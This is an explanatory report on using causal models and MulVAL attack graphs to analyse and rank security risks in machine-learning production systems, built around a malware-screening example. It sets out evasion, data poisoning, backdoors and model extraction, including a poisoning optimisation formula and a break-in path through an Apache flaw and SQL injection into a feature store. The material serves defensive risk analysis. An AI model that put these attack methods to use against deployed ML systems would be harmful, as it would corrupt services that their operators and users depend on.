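# Causal Models for Security Analysis and Risk Reduction in Machine-Learning Systems

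## Machine-learning systems, attacks on them and causal models

A causal model of a machine-learning system describes which components, data and attacker actions lead to which outcomes. An analyst can use it to trace how an attack might unfold, rank the risks and predict the effects of a countermeasure, which is any change to the system intended to lower the probability or harm of an attack. The approach combines computer security, where analysts have drawn graphs of attacks since the 1990s, with the theory of causal models from statistics, computer science and philosophy.

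Machine learning (ML) means fitting a program to example data instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program is called a model, and the fitting is called training. The model's output for a new input is called a prediction, even when it concerns the present, as in "this email is spam".

### From a model on one machine to a production system

A company that uses a machine-learning model commercially usually also builds data stores, a training process, a place to keep finished models, a service that answers requests and a way to monitor the quality of the answers. Deployed together, the model and these parts form an ML production system. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists fifteen components of a typical system, using Uber's Michelangelo and Google's TensorFlow Extended as reference platforms.

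Data arrives in a data lake, a large store of raw records. An extraction component selects and joins the records the task needs, and a validation component checks each new batch for anomalies and statistical shifts, so that the model does not learn something false. Preparation cleans the data and turns it into features, the measured properties the model works on, such as a file's size or the system functions it calls. Software, people or both label each example with the right answer. The features go into the feature store, a database of processed data for training, and the training component fits a model to them. The finished model goes into a model repository with its version number, settings and test scores.

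The system tests a new model before it replaces the old one. In offline tests, the system scores the model on data not used in training and compares the result with a baseline. In online tests, the new model answers a small share of real requests, and the system keeps whichever of the two models performs better. The prediction service then runs the chosen model, often behind a web interface, and a monitoring component checks for declines in performance.

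A research pipeline has far fewer parts than a production pipeline. Bitton and colleagues describe a data scientist who works with a fixed dataset on a single machine, runs a script by hand to start each step, and delivers a trained model and a report. In production, the data are live, the work runs on a cluster of computers, and software starts each step and passes its result to the next. Many of the extra parts exist because of concept drift, which is change in the patterns in live data. A model that fitted last year's data gets worse as the patterns change, so the system has to retrain often on fresh data.

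For security, the retraining probably matters more than the number of parts. On the researcher's machine, a changed data file affects the model only if a person retrains it. In a system that retrains on a schedule, anyone who can change the data can change the model without touching the model file, unless the automatic checks stop them. The feature store is an especially good place to change the data, since it can supply both training and live predictions.

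### What attackers need and what they gain

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on ML (AI 100-2). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. The attacker's goals are familiar from the rest of computer security: to make a system unusable, to make it produce wrong answers that suit the attacker, or to get restricted information out of it. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model's architecture and its settings, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send queries and read the answers.

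| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Control over an input to the deployed model; queries or knowledge of the model help | A wrong output for that input |
| Poisoning | Control over part of the training data | A model that fails in general, or on inputs of the attacker's choice |
| Privacy attack | Often only the ability to query the model | Information about the training data |
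| Model theft | Often only the ability to query the model | Details of the model, or a copy that does the same job |

Evasion changes an input so that a deployed model gives the wrong output, without changing the model itself. An attacker with white-box knowledge can treat this as an optimisation problem, computing how the output responds to small changes in the input and following that gradient until the label changes. Without that knowledge, the attacker can estimate the gradient from queries, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. The attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it and try the resulting input on the target. This can work because different models tend to learn overlapping boundaries between classes.

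Real attackers seem to get by with simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples (inputs modified to mislead the model). The attackers had used techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. Modifying malware is subject to a further constraint, because the modified program file still has to run.

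Poisoning changes training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. NIST's use of the term also includes model poisoning, where the attacker alters the model's parameters directly, but here "poisoning" without a qualifier means data poisoning. Some poisoning lowers a model's overall performance, which the usual metrics tend to reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction for a few chosen samples, and a backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that contains a trigger, such as a small patch in an image. A model with a backdoor may perform well on all other inputs, so comparing it with a baseline before deployment is weak protection against this attack.

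Attackers can sometimes poison a malware classifier without breaking into any system, by submitting files to the platforms from which it learns. Antivirus signatures or some other outside process then supply the labels. An attack in which the attacker chooses the examples but does not control their labels is called clean-label poisoning.

Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over the training process. But in all the incidents they list, the attackers relied on a model that kept updating after its release. In 2016 Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, someone got a ransomware family misclassified by submitting similar but not identical samples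 of it.

A privacy attack extracts information from a model without changing its behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training set, which is already damaging if the training set is a study of patients with a rare disease. Property inference recovers facts about the training set as a whole, such as the fraction of records with a sensitive attribute. Data reconstruction tries to recover the content of the records themselves.

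Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction and classes as a privacy attack, has had more mixed success. Researchers have extracted several kinds of model from online services by querying them, but exact extraction is impossible, and even making a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in general. A rough copy can still be useful. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since an attacker who knows the model's architecture and parameters can use white-box methods to prepare evasion.

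Model theft followed by evasion is already a chain of attacks, and realistic chains can also include ordinary break-ins. An intruder who copies the model file from the repository gets everything that extraction could have yielded, without using any ML technique. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Research on attacks has a similar gap. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, which draws on the security evaluation of a product in large-scale use, reports that the vast majority of papers study neural networks in isolation. Some newer work also covers the operations around the model. For instance, *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) combines established cybersecurity standards with the identification of attacks on those operations. But to follow one chain from a break-in to a wrong prediction, an analyst also needs a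 single notation for all its steps.

### A causal model with three variables

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each, and the rule determines the variable's value from the values of its direct causes. In general form, the rule for a variable V is

V = f(direct causes of V, U)

where U stands for everything outside the model that also bears on V. If one draws an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, the result is a directed graph. As long as the arrows form no loop, the outside factors settle the value of every variable.

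Take three variables, each of which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- A: an intruder has altered the feature store.
- R: automatic retraining is on.
- M: the model in service is corrupted.

The rules are

A = U_A

R = U_R

M = A × R

A and R have no causes inside the causal model. U_A covers whatever determines whether an intruder gets into the store, and U_R covers the operator's reasons for having retraining on or off. M is 1 only when A and R are both 1, because altered data don't affect the machine-learning model until a training run uses them, and a training run on clean data produces a clean model.

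The equals sign works like assignment in a programming language, so the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse. This direction makes the rule for M causal. Replacing a corrupted model with a clean one does not clean the store, even though ordinary algebra would allow the rule to be solved for A.

The rule is also simpler than any real system. Validation may catch the altered data before training, in which case the analyst adds a variable C, equal to 1 when validation catches the data, and writes M = A × R × (1 − C). An alteration may also be too small to change the model, and then the rule for M needs its own outside factor. The three variables cover a single training run, so a system that retrains every hour needs a new copy of them for each hour. This applies to the example system in the following sections, a prediction service from Bitton and colleagues with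 malware screening added as its task.

Probabilities enter through the outside factors. Suppose, with purely illustrative figures, that an intruder has altered the store with probability 10%, and that the operator has retraining on half the time, independently of the intruder. The model is then corrupted with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%. An analyst can put three kinds of question to these rules:

- To observe is to learn the value of one variable and revise the estimates of the others: an analyst who does not know the retraining setting and finds the model clean should lower the probability of an altered store from 10% to about 5% (0.05 / 0.95).
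- To intervene is to set a variable, or replace its rule, from outside while all other rules stay as they were: an engineer who installs a clean backup makes M equal to 0, and the probability of an altered store stays at 10%.
- To ask what would have happened is to take a case that did occur, hold its outside factors fixed, change one variable and work through the rules again: if an intruder altered the store while retraining was on, the model came out corrupted, and with retraining off it would have stayed clean.

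So the analyst learns something about the store if she finds the model clean, but nothing if she made it clean herself. A table of how often A and M occur together cannot show this difference because it does not record which one causes the other.

### From attack graphs to causal models of ML

Graphs of attacks are older than most of the research on attacks against ML. *Continuous Quantitative Risk Management in Smart Grids Using Attack Defense Trees* traces them to the threat logic trees Weiss introduced in 1991, and the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023) cites a graph-based system from 1998 for analysing network vulnerabilities. An attack graph is a directed graph that shows which conditions an attacker needs for each step and what the attacker gains from it.

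*Integrated Clinical Environment Security Analysis Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how software can build such a graph automatically. The analyst supplies a model of the network, with its security conditions and a set of exploits, which are rules that turn one state of the network into another. The software looks for sequences of exploits that end in an unsafe state and joins them into a graph. People find the result hard to use because even a medium-sized network can contain dozens of possible attack routes, and the graph doesn't make clear which configuration setting to change.

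Some researchers moved to Bayesian networks, which are graphs without loops in which each variable has probabilities that depend on its direct parents. Analysts can use them to reason about how likely each state of a network is, although one of the best-known examples, by Poolsappasit and colleagues, focuses more on the likelihood of attacks than on their impact or cost. Researchers in fields far from ML have also found plain attack graphs inadequate. *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System* (2025), a paper on a train-control system, converts an attack graph into a causal one on the grounds that the original cannot handle causal relationships among the nodes or measure how the risk spreads over time.

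MulVAL, a widely known program for generating attack graphs, represents each computer by its installed software, running services, file permissions and network connections. Bitton and colleagues object that this leaves out what the software is for. The omission matters for ML systems because an attacker who manipulates training data, rather than an arbitrary file, can influence the model's decisions and so do damage well beyond the computer that holds the data. They therefore extended MulVAL to cover attacks on ML and added a severity score for such attacks based on the judgement of security experts.

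A year later, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) addressed the same gap in *Attacks on ML Systems*. The five researchers, from Penn State, NIST and California State University, write in their abstract that existing approaches, made for company software and networks, are "no longer very suitable for analyzing ML systems". They outline a vision for meeting two challenges specific to ML and describe it as an initial step.

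One of the five, Anoop Singhal of NIST, later published two papers titled *Modeling and Security Analysis of Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. Singhal (2024) is a two-page paper in the proceedings of a workshop in Porto, and Singhal (2025) is an eight-page paper from an IEEE conference in Pittsburgh. The abstract under that title appears on NIST's project page *Measuring Security Risk in Enterprise Networks* (2016), which the institute has kept up to date. In the abstract, Singhal writes that existing frameworks for analysing causality in security "fail to sufficiently handle the new causality relationships, notions and elements" that ML systems introduce. He proposes a new way to model those relationships, applies it to an example, and discusses its use for security analysis and risk reduction. The threats he has in mind include data poisoning and adversarial examples.

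The complaint holds for tools that describe a computer only by its software and permissions. In the three-variable case, the altered store corrupts the model through a training run that works exactly as designed, so such a tool has no software flaw to list. The complaint is less clearly true of the extended MulVAL, which already covers attacks on ML. Even there, an attack graph mainly records what an attacker can achieve. The operator switches retraining on for good reasons, and an analyst who wants to know what switching it off would do needs to include it in the causal model as a separate variable.

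## Building the causal graph and finding attack paths

To build an attack graph, an analyst lists the parts of a system, the connections between them and the known flaws in each, and works out which combinations let an attacker get further. Bitton and colleagues did this for a small ML production system, which they describe as simplified and vulnerable. This report uses their components, connections and flaws, but they do not say what the model predicts, so it adds the task of malware screening. A client uploads a file, and the prediction service returns "malicious" or "benign".

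### The example system

Two of the system's eight components are firewalls, which divide the network into three zones: the Internet, a demilitarised zone (DMZ) for machines that must respond to requests from outside, and an internal network for the rest.

| Component | Zone | Role | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client application | Internet | Uploads files and receives verdicts | An attacker can pose as a legitimate client |
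| Web server | DMZ | Hosts the company's website | Its version of the Apache software lets a remote attacker run any code |
| Prediction service | DMZ | Runs the current model on uploaded files | The model is open to evasion and poisoning |
| Feature store | Internal | Holds the processed training data | SQL injection |
| Training server | Internal | Produces a new model every hour | None listed |
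| Model repository | Internal | Keeps finished models, with versions and test scores | None listed |
| Firewall 1 | Internet/DMZ border | Lets Internet traffic reach the web server and the prediction service | None listed |
| Firewall 2 | DMZ/internal border | Lets the web server and the prediction service reach the feature store | None listed |

SQL injection is a flaw that lets an attacker hide database commands in an ordinary request. Here it would let the attacker change the data in the feature store. The feature store does not face the Internet, so the attacker must first control a machine whose traffic firewall 2 lets through, either the web server or the prediction service.

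The training server fits each new model to the current contents of the feature store and deploys it. Bitton and colleagues left out online testing for simplicity. They also don't say where the labels are stored, so we assume that the feature store holds them along with the features.

### From an inventory to a graph

The analyst can add the nodes and arrows in six groups:

1. **Assets.** These include the training data, the model, the stored copies of earlier models and the prediction service. The training data get a node of their own, separate from the machine that holds them.
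2. **Data flows.** Features go from the store to the training server, models go from there to the repository and the prediction service, and files and verdicts pass between client and service.
3. **Attacker access.** At the start the attacker can reach the web server and the prediction service, and can do whatever a client can do. They have to gain all other access.
4. **Attacker knowledge.** The attacker knows that the model sorts files into malicious and benign, and may have a collection of similar files.
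5. **Attack steps.** Each step joins the conditions it needs to the new access or effect it produces.
6. **Harmful outcome.** A malicious file gets the verdict "benign".

An analyst who copies the graph's arrows from the published firewall rules can miss a data flow. The new model has to get from the internal network to the prediction service every hour, yet no connection in those rules would carry it, so the graph would lack the arrow by which a corrupted model enters service. Which side opens the connection also affects the attack paths. An intruder on the prediction service may be able to reach the repository if the service fetches its models from there, but gains no such route if the training server sends them out.

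Data flows also differ from attack steps in that the attacker does not have to carry them out. Once altered data are in the store, the attacker only has to wait for the next training run.

### How MulVAL derives the steps

An analyst can draw the steps by hand for eight components, but hardly for eight hundred. Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) describe MulVAL ("multihost, multistage vulnerability analysis"), a tool that derives the steps from logical rules.

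The tool starts from basic facts, which come from the analyst or from scanning software. Examples are "the web server runs a flawed version of Apache" and "firewall 1 lets Internet traffic reach the web server". Rules then produce derived facts, such as "the attacker can run code on the web server". Ou and colleagues wrote the rules in Datalog, a logic-programming language, where each has the form

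L₀ :- L₁, …, Lₙ

This means that L₀ is true if L₁ to Lₙ are all true.

Under one ordinary rule, if a program that listens for network traffic has a flaw that lets a remote attacker gain privileges, and the attacker can send traffic to it, then the attacker can run any code on its machine with the program's privileges. The rule names no particular program, so it also applies to flaws discovered later. Attacks can spread under another rule, because an attacker who can run code on one machine can send traffic to any other machine that the firewalls let it reach. MulVAL applies its rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

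The resulting logical attack graph shows how each derived fact came about. It has a set of basic facts N_p, a set of derived facts N_d and a set of steps N_r, where a step is one application of a rule. Its arrows E satisfy

E ⊆ ((N_p ∪ N_d) × N_r) ∪ (N_r × N_d)

An arrow runs either from a fact to a step that needs it, or from a step to the derived fact it produces. A step is an AND node because all the facts that lead into it must be true. A derived fact is an OR node because any one of the steps that lead into it is enough. For instance, in the extension by Bitton and colleagues, an attacker can know a model either by reading the model file or because the model is public.

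An earlier tool followed every possible sequence of changes to a network, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the network's size. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* introduced logical attack graphs partly because their size grows only polynomially. On an ordinary PC of the time, Ou and colleagues analysed a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds.

The saving depends on the assumption that an attacker never loses what they have gained. This is reasonable when the only question is whether the attacker can reach a goal, but it fits less well when the defender can undo a gain, for example by replacing a poisoned model with one trained on clean data. The derived fact "the model is corrupted" stays true in the graph no matter how many times the model is retrained on clean data.

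Even a small graph can change which flaws an administrator patches. On a real network with seven hundred users, a scan found four flaws in the workstations. MulVAL showed that only one gave an outsider a way in. The other three required an account on the machine, and only trusted users had one. The administrators patched only the flaw open to outsiders and avoided restarting machines that had been running for months.

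### What a graph for machine learning has to add

The original MulVAL also has rules about files. An attacker who can run code as some user can read and change that user's files. An attacker who can change a user's files can replace a program with a Trojan horse, which runs the attacker's code as that user when the user starts it. The tool could therefore already follow some attacks through a changed file, but only if the file was a program.

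Training data are not a program that a user runs. If the graph treats them like any other file, the path ends at "the attacker can change this file" and never reaches a wrong verdict. An administrator could still have MulVAL report the access as a policy violation, but the report would concern a database on the internal network and would not link it to the prediction service. In the 2005 version of MulVAL, the path would have ended even earlier, because that version had no rules for flaws that only let an attacker alter data, such as the injection flaw in the example.

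Bitton and colleagues added more than fifty rules, along with new kinds of basic facts. Five of the additions matter most for the example system:

- **The link from data to model.** A basic fact names a dataset, the machine that stores it and the model that learns from it. Other facts describe jobs that turn one dataset into another, so the graph can follow a change in the raw records through to the features.
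- **Automatic retraining.** A basic fact records that the system keeps retraining the model.
- **Query access.** The attacker gains it by reaching a prediction service that accepts their requests. The rules distinguish services that return a confidence score from those that return only a decision, and full access from limited access.
- **Knowledge of the task.** The attacker knows in general terms what goes into the model and what comes out.
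- **Substitute data.** The attacker has a dataset that resembles the real training data.

Task knowledge and substitute data differ from what an ordinary attack graph contains because no firewall or password protects them. *Towards Secure MLOps* lists where attackers find them: research papers and preprints, technical blogs, company websites, app stores and public datasets. A malware-screening provider, for example, would struggle to hide the task because it has to tell customers what the service does.

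The new rule for poisoning shows how the additions work together. Under it, an attacker can get a wrong output for an input they choose if ten conditions hold. Two are that an attacker and a model exist. Three concern preparation: the attacker knows the task, has substitute data, and can expect an attack prepared on one model to work on this one. Four concern delivery: the model is susceptible to poisoned examples, the attacker can write to the training data and to the labels, and the system will retrain. The last is at least limited query access, which the attacker needs to submit the file that the poisoned model is supposed to let through.

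The attacker needs substitute data because preparing the poison involves training models. Let D be the substitute data, P the poisoned examples and T the files that the attacker wants the model to get wrong, with their correct labels. The attacker looks for the P that solves

maximise L(T; w(P)), where w(P) is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P; w)

Here w is the model's parameters and L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are. The inner minimisation is an ordinary training run on data that include the poison. The outer maximisation changes the poison until the trained model does as badly as possible on T. The attacker can't test each candidate poison on the company's training server, so they use their own model and rely on the poison also working on the company's.

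### The two published paths

Bitton and colleagues limited their graph to one harmful outcome (a wrong output for a chosen input) and two types of attack so that it would stay readable. MulVAL found two main attack paths.

In the direct evasion path, the attacker reaches the prediction service through firewall 1, which has to let clients in, and gains query access by posing as a client. With that access and knowledge of the task, they can look for a version of the malicious file that the model classifies as benign. Bitton and colleagues chose an evasion attack that estimates the gradient from the model's decisions alone, so hiding the confidence scores from clients would not block this path.

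In direct evasion, the attacker never exploits a software flaw or enters the company's network, so a scanner that looks only for known software flaws would report nothing.

The poisoning path takes five steps:

| Step | Conditions | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firewall 1 lets Internet traffic reach the web server | Network access to the web server |
| 2 | Network access to the web server; the flaw in Apache | Control of the web server |
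| 3 | Control of the web server; firewall 2 lets it reach the feature store | Network access to the feature store |
| 4 | Network access to the feature store; the injection flaw | The ability to change features and labels |
| 5 | The ability to change features and labels; hourly retraining; a susceptible model; task knowledge; substitute data; some query access | A wrong verdict on a chosen file |

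Steps 1 to 4 are an ordinary break-in. Ou and colleagues describe a similar but much older attack, in which the intruder takes over a web server, moves on to a file server and changes programs there that users later run on their workstations. An unsuspecting user completes the last stage of that attack by starting a program, whereas the poisoning path relies on the hourly training run, which is more dependable than a user because it runs on schedule.

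The poisoning path is really a tree whose branches meet at the last step. Step 5 depends on the break-in and also on facts unrelated to it: what the attacker knows, which data they own and what a client may query. One of these branches, query access, is also part of direct evasion.

### Which removals break a path

The graph translates readily into the rules of a causal model. Give each fact the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. An AND node then becomes a product and an OR node becomes a maximum. Let A stand for an altered feature store, R for automatic retraining and M for a corrupted model, as in the three-variable model. The rules for the example system are

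control of web server = access to web server × Apache flaw

A = control of web server × web server's opening in firewall 2 × injection flaw

M = A × R × task knowledge × substitute data × poisoning weakness

direct evasion = query access × task knowledge × evasion weakness

wrong verdict = max(direct evasion, M × query access)

A derived fact in an attack graph means that the attacker *can* do something, whereas a variable in a causal model describes what happens. The two agree if the attacker attempts every available step. If the attacker might skip some steps, each step needs a further factor that is 1 if the attacker tries it.

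To see which conditions a path depends on, the analyst sets one of them to 0 and works through the rules again:

| Condition removed | Direct evasion | Poisoning through the web server |
|---|---|---|
| All query access | Broken | Broken |
| The attacker's knowledge of the task | Broken | Broken |
| Full query access, with limited access remaining | Broken | Open |
| The model's weakness to evasion | Broken | Open |
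| The flaw in Apache | Open | Broken |
| The web server's opening in firewall 2 | Open | Broken |
| The injection flaw | Open | Broken |
| Automatic retraining | Open | Broken |
| The attacker's substitute data | Open | Broken |
| The model's weakness to poisoning | Open | Broken |

Only two conditions would break both paths if removed, and removing either is impractical because a screening service has to accept queries and its customers have to know what it does. So the company needs at least two changes, one for each path. The poisoning path offers more choice because it has more conditions, several of which can be removed through ordinary maintenance. For direct evasion, the company can limit queries or make the model harder to fool. Bitton and colleagues trace such weaknesses to inherent limits of the learning algorithms, so the company can't expect a patch.

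Some entries in the table are less reliable than they look. Switching off automatic retraining breaks the poisoning path, but an engineer who later retrains by hand on the same data reopens it. The entry for query access is doubtful because the poisoning rule requires the attacker to have query access to submit the prepared file. In this task, the attacker could instead email the file to a customer whose own software uploads it for screening. The rule is therefore too strict for this use, and a graph built on it would show an open path as broken.

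### Paths outside the published graph

Firewall 2 lets both the web server and the prediction service reach the feature store. The published graph contains no attack path along the prediction service's connection, because that service has no known flaw that would let an attacker run code on it. One such flaw would open a third path. The attacker would take over the prediction service, reach the feature store, exploit the injection flaw and poison the data as before. Such a flaw is plausible because the service has to parse files from strangers.

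With this path, the rule for the altered store becomes

A = max(control of web server × its opening, control of prediction service × its opening) × injection flaw

Fixing Apache or closing the web server's opening in firewall 2 no longer stops the poisoning attack. Fixing the injection flaw still does, because both routes go through it. The three repairs looked equally good in the published graph, and the difference appears only when the analyst allows for a flaw that nobody has found yet.

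Ou and colleagues built support for such questions into MulVAL. The analyst can have the tool assume a flaw in each program in turn and report whether an attacker could then violate the policy. For a network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of program, this took 12 seconds with one assumed flaw at a time and 273 seconds with two. It would take almost no time for the example system.

An intruder on the prediction service would have quicker options than poisoning. They could change the verdicts before the service returns them, which requires no machine-learning technique. They could also read the model file, since the service must have a copy, and use white-box methods to prepare evasion attacks. The extended MulVAL has a rule for this kind of model access, so the second option would have appeared in the graph if Bitton and colleagues had not limited the graph to two attack types. The first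 option needs a new rule under which an attacker who controls the machine also controls the verdicts it returns.

Another possible route requires no break-in. If the prediction service saves the features of uploaded files for later training, every client can add examples to the training data by using the service. The poisoning rule would not cover this route because it requires write access to the labels, which clean-label poisoning does not need. An inventory of machines and connections would not reveal the route either, because it does not record what the service does with files after it has answered.

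Such an inventory can also omit the decisions that software makes with a model's output. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* reports that in deployed products with millions of users, flaws often came from the way program logic combined the outputs of several models, and that improving the individual models did not fix them. If the company adds a second model and lets a file through when either model classifies it as benign, an attacker has to fool only one of the two, which makes the attack easier. The attacker has to fool both if the logic requires both models to classify the file as benign. A graph with one node for "prediction service" looks the same in either case.

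### How complete can the graph be?

If the graph contains an attack path, the analyst can check each of its conditions. If it doesn't, such an attack may be impossible, or a fact or rule may be missing. The analyst generally can't tell which from the graph alone.

Facts are easier to collect for ordinary software than for models. Scanners and public databases report that a certain version of Apache has a certain flaw, but the analyst has to supply the fact "this model is susceptible to poisoning". Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues (2025) had the same trouble in *ATAG*, which extends MulVAL to applications made of several language-model agents. They found no standard database of language-model flaws, so they started one.

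The coverage of the rules is easier to measure, since there are catalogues to compare them with. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used against ordinary computer systems. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) gathered every published set of MulVAL rules and compared them with this catalogue. The rules covered 42 of 205 techniques, or about 20%, but those 42 account for 34% of the recorded uses by known attacker groups. Tayouri and colleagues still concluded that MulVAL was not yet a reliable tool for assessing risk.

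The gaps are uneven, and no published rule expressed any of the 16 techniques attackers use to study a target and gather resources before an attack. In the example system, these techniques provide task knowledge and substitute data, but the graph takes both as given. This matters little for a public service, but for a company that keeps its model's purpose secret, the graph would leave out the steps where secrecy could fail. The comparison also does not measure the quality of the ML rules, because ATT&CK did not cover attacks on ML.

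MITRE has a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on machine-learning systems. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) checked it against other sources. They collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database (a public collection of reported failures and abuses) and 55 from research papers. Their examples of threats missing from ATLAS include the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, the leaking of training data that a model has memorised, and attacks that use a model's own comparisons between candidate prompts to find better ones.

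The list of 93 threats is also incomplete. Foundjem and colleagues took their papers from a random sample of 300 out of 4,820 search results and used a language model to extract the threats. Their copy of ATLAS ended in 2024, and MITRE keeps adding to it, so some of the gaps may have closed. The examples also mostly concern language models and would change little in the graph of a file screener. Still, the study shows that an analyst who takes rules from a single catalogue will miss attacks already described elsewhere. The gaps differ between collections. For example, Bitton and colleagues already included the theft of models through queries in their threat categories in 2021.

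Adding rules can also give a graph too many paths. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) used software to translate the output of three scanners into MulVAL facts, and language models to help write the rules. They tested the result on 54 web-hacking exercises in which they knew the relevant types of flaw. MulVAL found at least one path to the goal in every exercise. On average, though, the paths included only 53.7% of the relevant types, and 83.9% of the paths had nothing to do with them. This was an early prototype tested on web exercises, so a careful analyst who knows the system should do better. Still, finding a path to the goal does not show that the graph is complete, since in many of the exercises MulVAL found one but missed relevant flaws.

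## Estimating and ranking the risks

The attack graph of the example system has two open paths, direct evasion and poisoning through the web server, but it doesn't show which is the greater threat. To rank them, the analyst has to estimate the risk of each path over a stated period:

risk = probability of the harmful outcome × size of the harm

Most methods for assessing information security multiply these two quantities, according to *Continuous Quantitative Risk Management in Smart Grids Using Attack Defense Trees*. Good figures for either quantity are hard to find.

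### From single steps to whole paths

Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, give each attack step the probability that it succeeds once all its conditions hold. The probabilities then combine along the graph. An AND node requires everything that leads into it, so for independent events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ

P(AND) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

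An OR node fails only if every way of reaching it fails, so

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Events are independent if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the others. Bitton and colleagues write the OR rule as a sum that corrects for double counting. They multiply the probabilities within each term, so they also assume independence.

In one of Singhal and Ou's examples, an attacker must take over a web server (probability 0.2) and then a database server (0.6), so the whole path has a probability of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The database flaw has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, but few attackers would get far enough to use it.

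A larger example adds office workstations with a flawed browser. An employee may open a malicious page (probability 0.8), or may visit the company's own website after the attacker has taken it over (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). At least one of these happens with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.82. An attack on the browser flaw then succeeds with probability 0.9, so the attacker gets into a workstation with probability 0.82 × 0.9 ≈ 0.74.

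The OR rule gives a wrong answer when an analyst applies it to whole paths that share a step. In the example system, the possible third path through the prediction service shares the injection flaw with the path through the web server. Suppose an attacker can take over the prediction service with probability 0.35 (an illustrative figure) and the web server with probability 0.71, and can exploit the injection flaw with probability 0.61. Treating the paths as independent gives 1 − (1 − 0.71 × 0.61) × (1 − 0.35 × 0.61) = 0.554. The correct calculation combines the two takeovers first and then multiplies by the probability for the shared flaw, which gives (1 − 0.29 × 0.65) × 0.61 = 0.495. The first result is too high because it assumes that an attacker who fails to exploit the flaw from one machine gets an independent second chance from the other.

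An analyst can rearrange a graph this small by hand. In large graphs, the shared steps overlap and some routes form loops. Singhal and Ou consider handling loops correctly one of the main unsolved problems.

### How eight experts scored the attacks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is an industry standard that rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. It has no ratings for attacks on ML. Bitton and colleagues built their own severity score for these attacks using the analytic hierarchy process, which turns comparisons between pairs of items into weights.

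People compare two items more accurately than they rank a long list, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty attributes would need 190 comparisons. If the analyst first sorts them into five groups of four, an expert makes only 30 comparisons within the groups and 10 between them. Bitton and colleagues used four main groups: what the attacker must have and know, how complex the attack is, what impact it has, and how well it performs.

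In one question, experts judged whether it is harder for an attacker to obtain data that resemble the training set or to gain control over what a sensor records, and rated how much harder on a nine-level scale. Suppose an expert judges A to be twice as hard as B, and B three times as hard as C. Then A should be six times as hard as C, and weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 fit all three answers. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so the method calculates a consistency ratio for each expert. Experts whose ratio exceeded 0.1 had to revise their answers.

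Eight experts completed the questionnaire. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), where values above 0.6 count as strong. They considered the deployed model file the hardest for an attacker to access. They also rated training data and labels as hard to access, but substitute data as easy. Evasion attacks that need only the model's decisions ranked among the most severe because they require little of the attacker. Poisoning attacks scored relatively low despite their impact, which Bitton and colleagues attribute to the attacker's need to write to the training set.

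That general score is a poor guide to any particular system. In the example system, an attacker can get write access through two known software flaws, while a service that learns from its customers' uploads lets anyone add training examples. Bitton and colleagues therefore take only the impact and performance ratings from the scoring system for their risk formula, and use the graph to account for the difficulty of access. Multiplying a path's probability by the overall severity score would count that difficulty twice.

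The agreement of 0.75 is also no evidence that the experts were right, since eight people with similar training may share the same mistakes. In the questionnaire, the experts judged how much each attribute matters, not how often attacks succeed.

### The published ranking

Bitton and colleagues base the probabilities for software flaws on the CVSS attack complexity rating: 0.71 for low, 0.61 for medium and 0.35 for high. For attacks on ML, they use the same three numbers but base them on how well the attack performs. Any fact that isn't a weakness gets a probability of 1. For harm, they assign 0.33 to tampering and 0.66 to tampering combined with denial of service.

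| | Direct evasion | Poisoning through the web server |
|---|---|---|
| Apache flaw | not needed | 0.71 |
| Injection flaw | not needed | 0.61 |
| Attack on the model | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Probability of the whole path | 0.61 | 0.152 |
| Harm | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Risk | 0.201 | 0.100 |

Evasion poses twice as much risk as poisoning, although it does half as much harm. Bitton and colleagues therefore suggest dealing with evasion first. Poisoning ranks lower mainly because the attacker has to exploit two other flaws before reaching the training data.

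If an attacker tries both paths once, and the two are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.61) × (1 − 0.152) = 1 − 0.39 × 0.848 = 0.669

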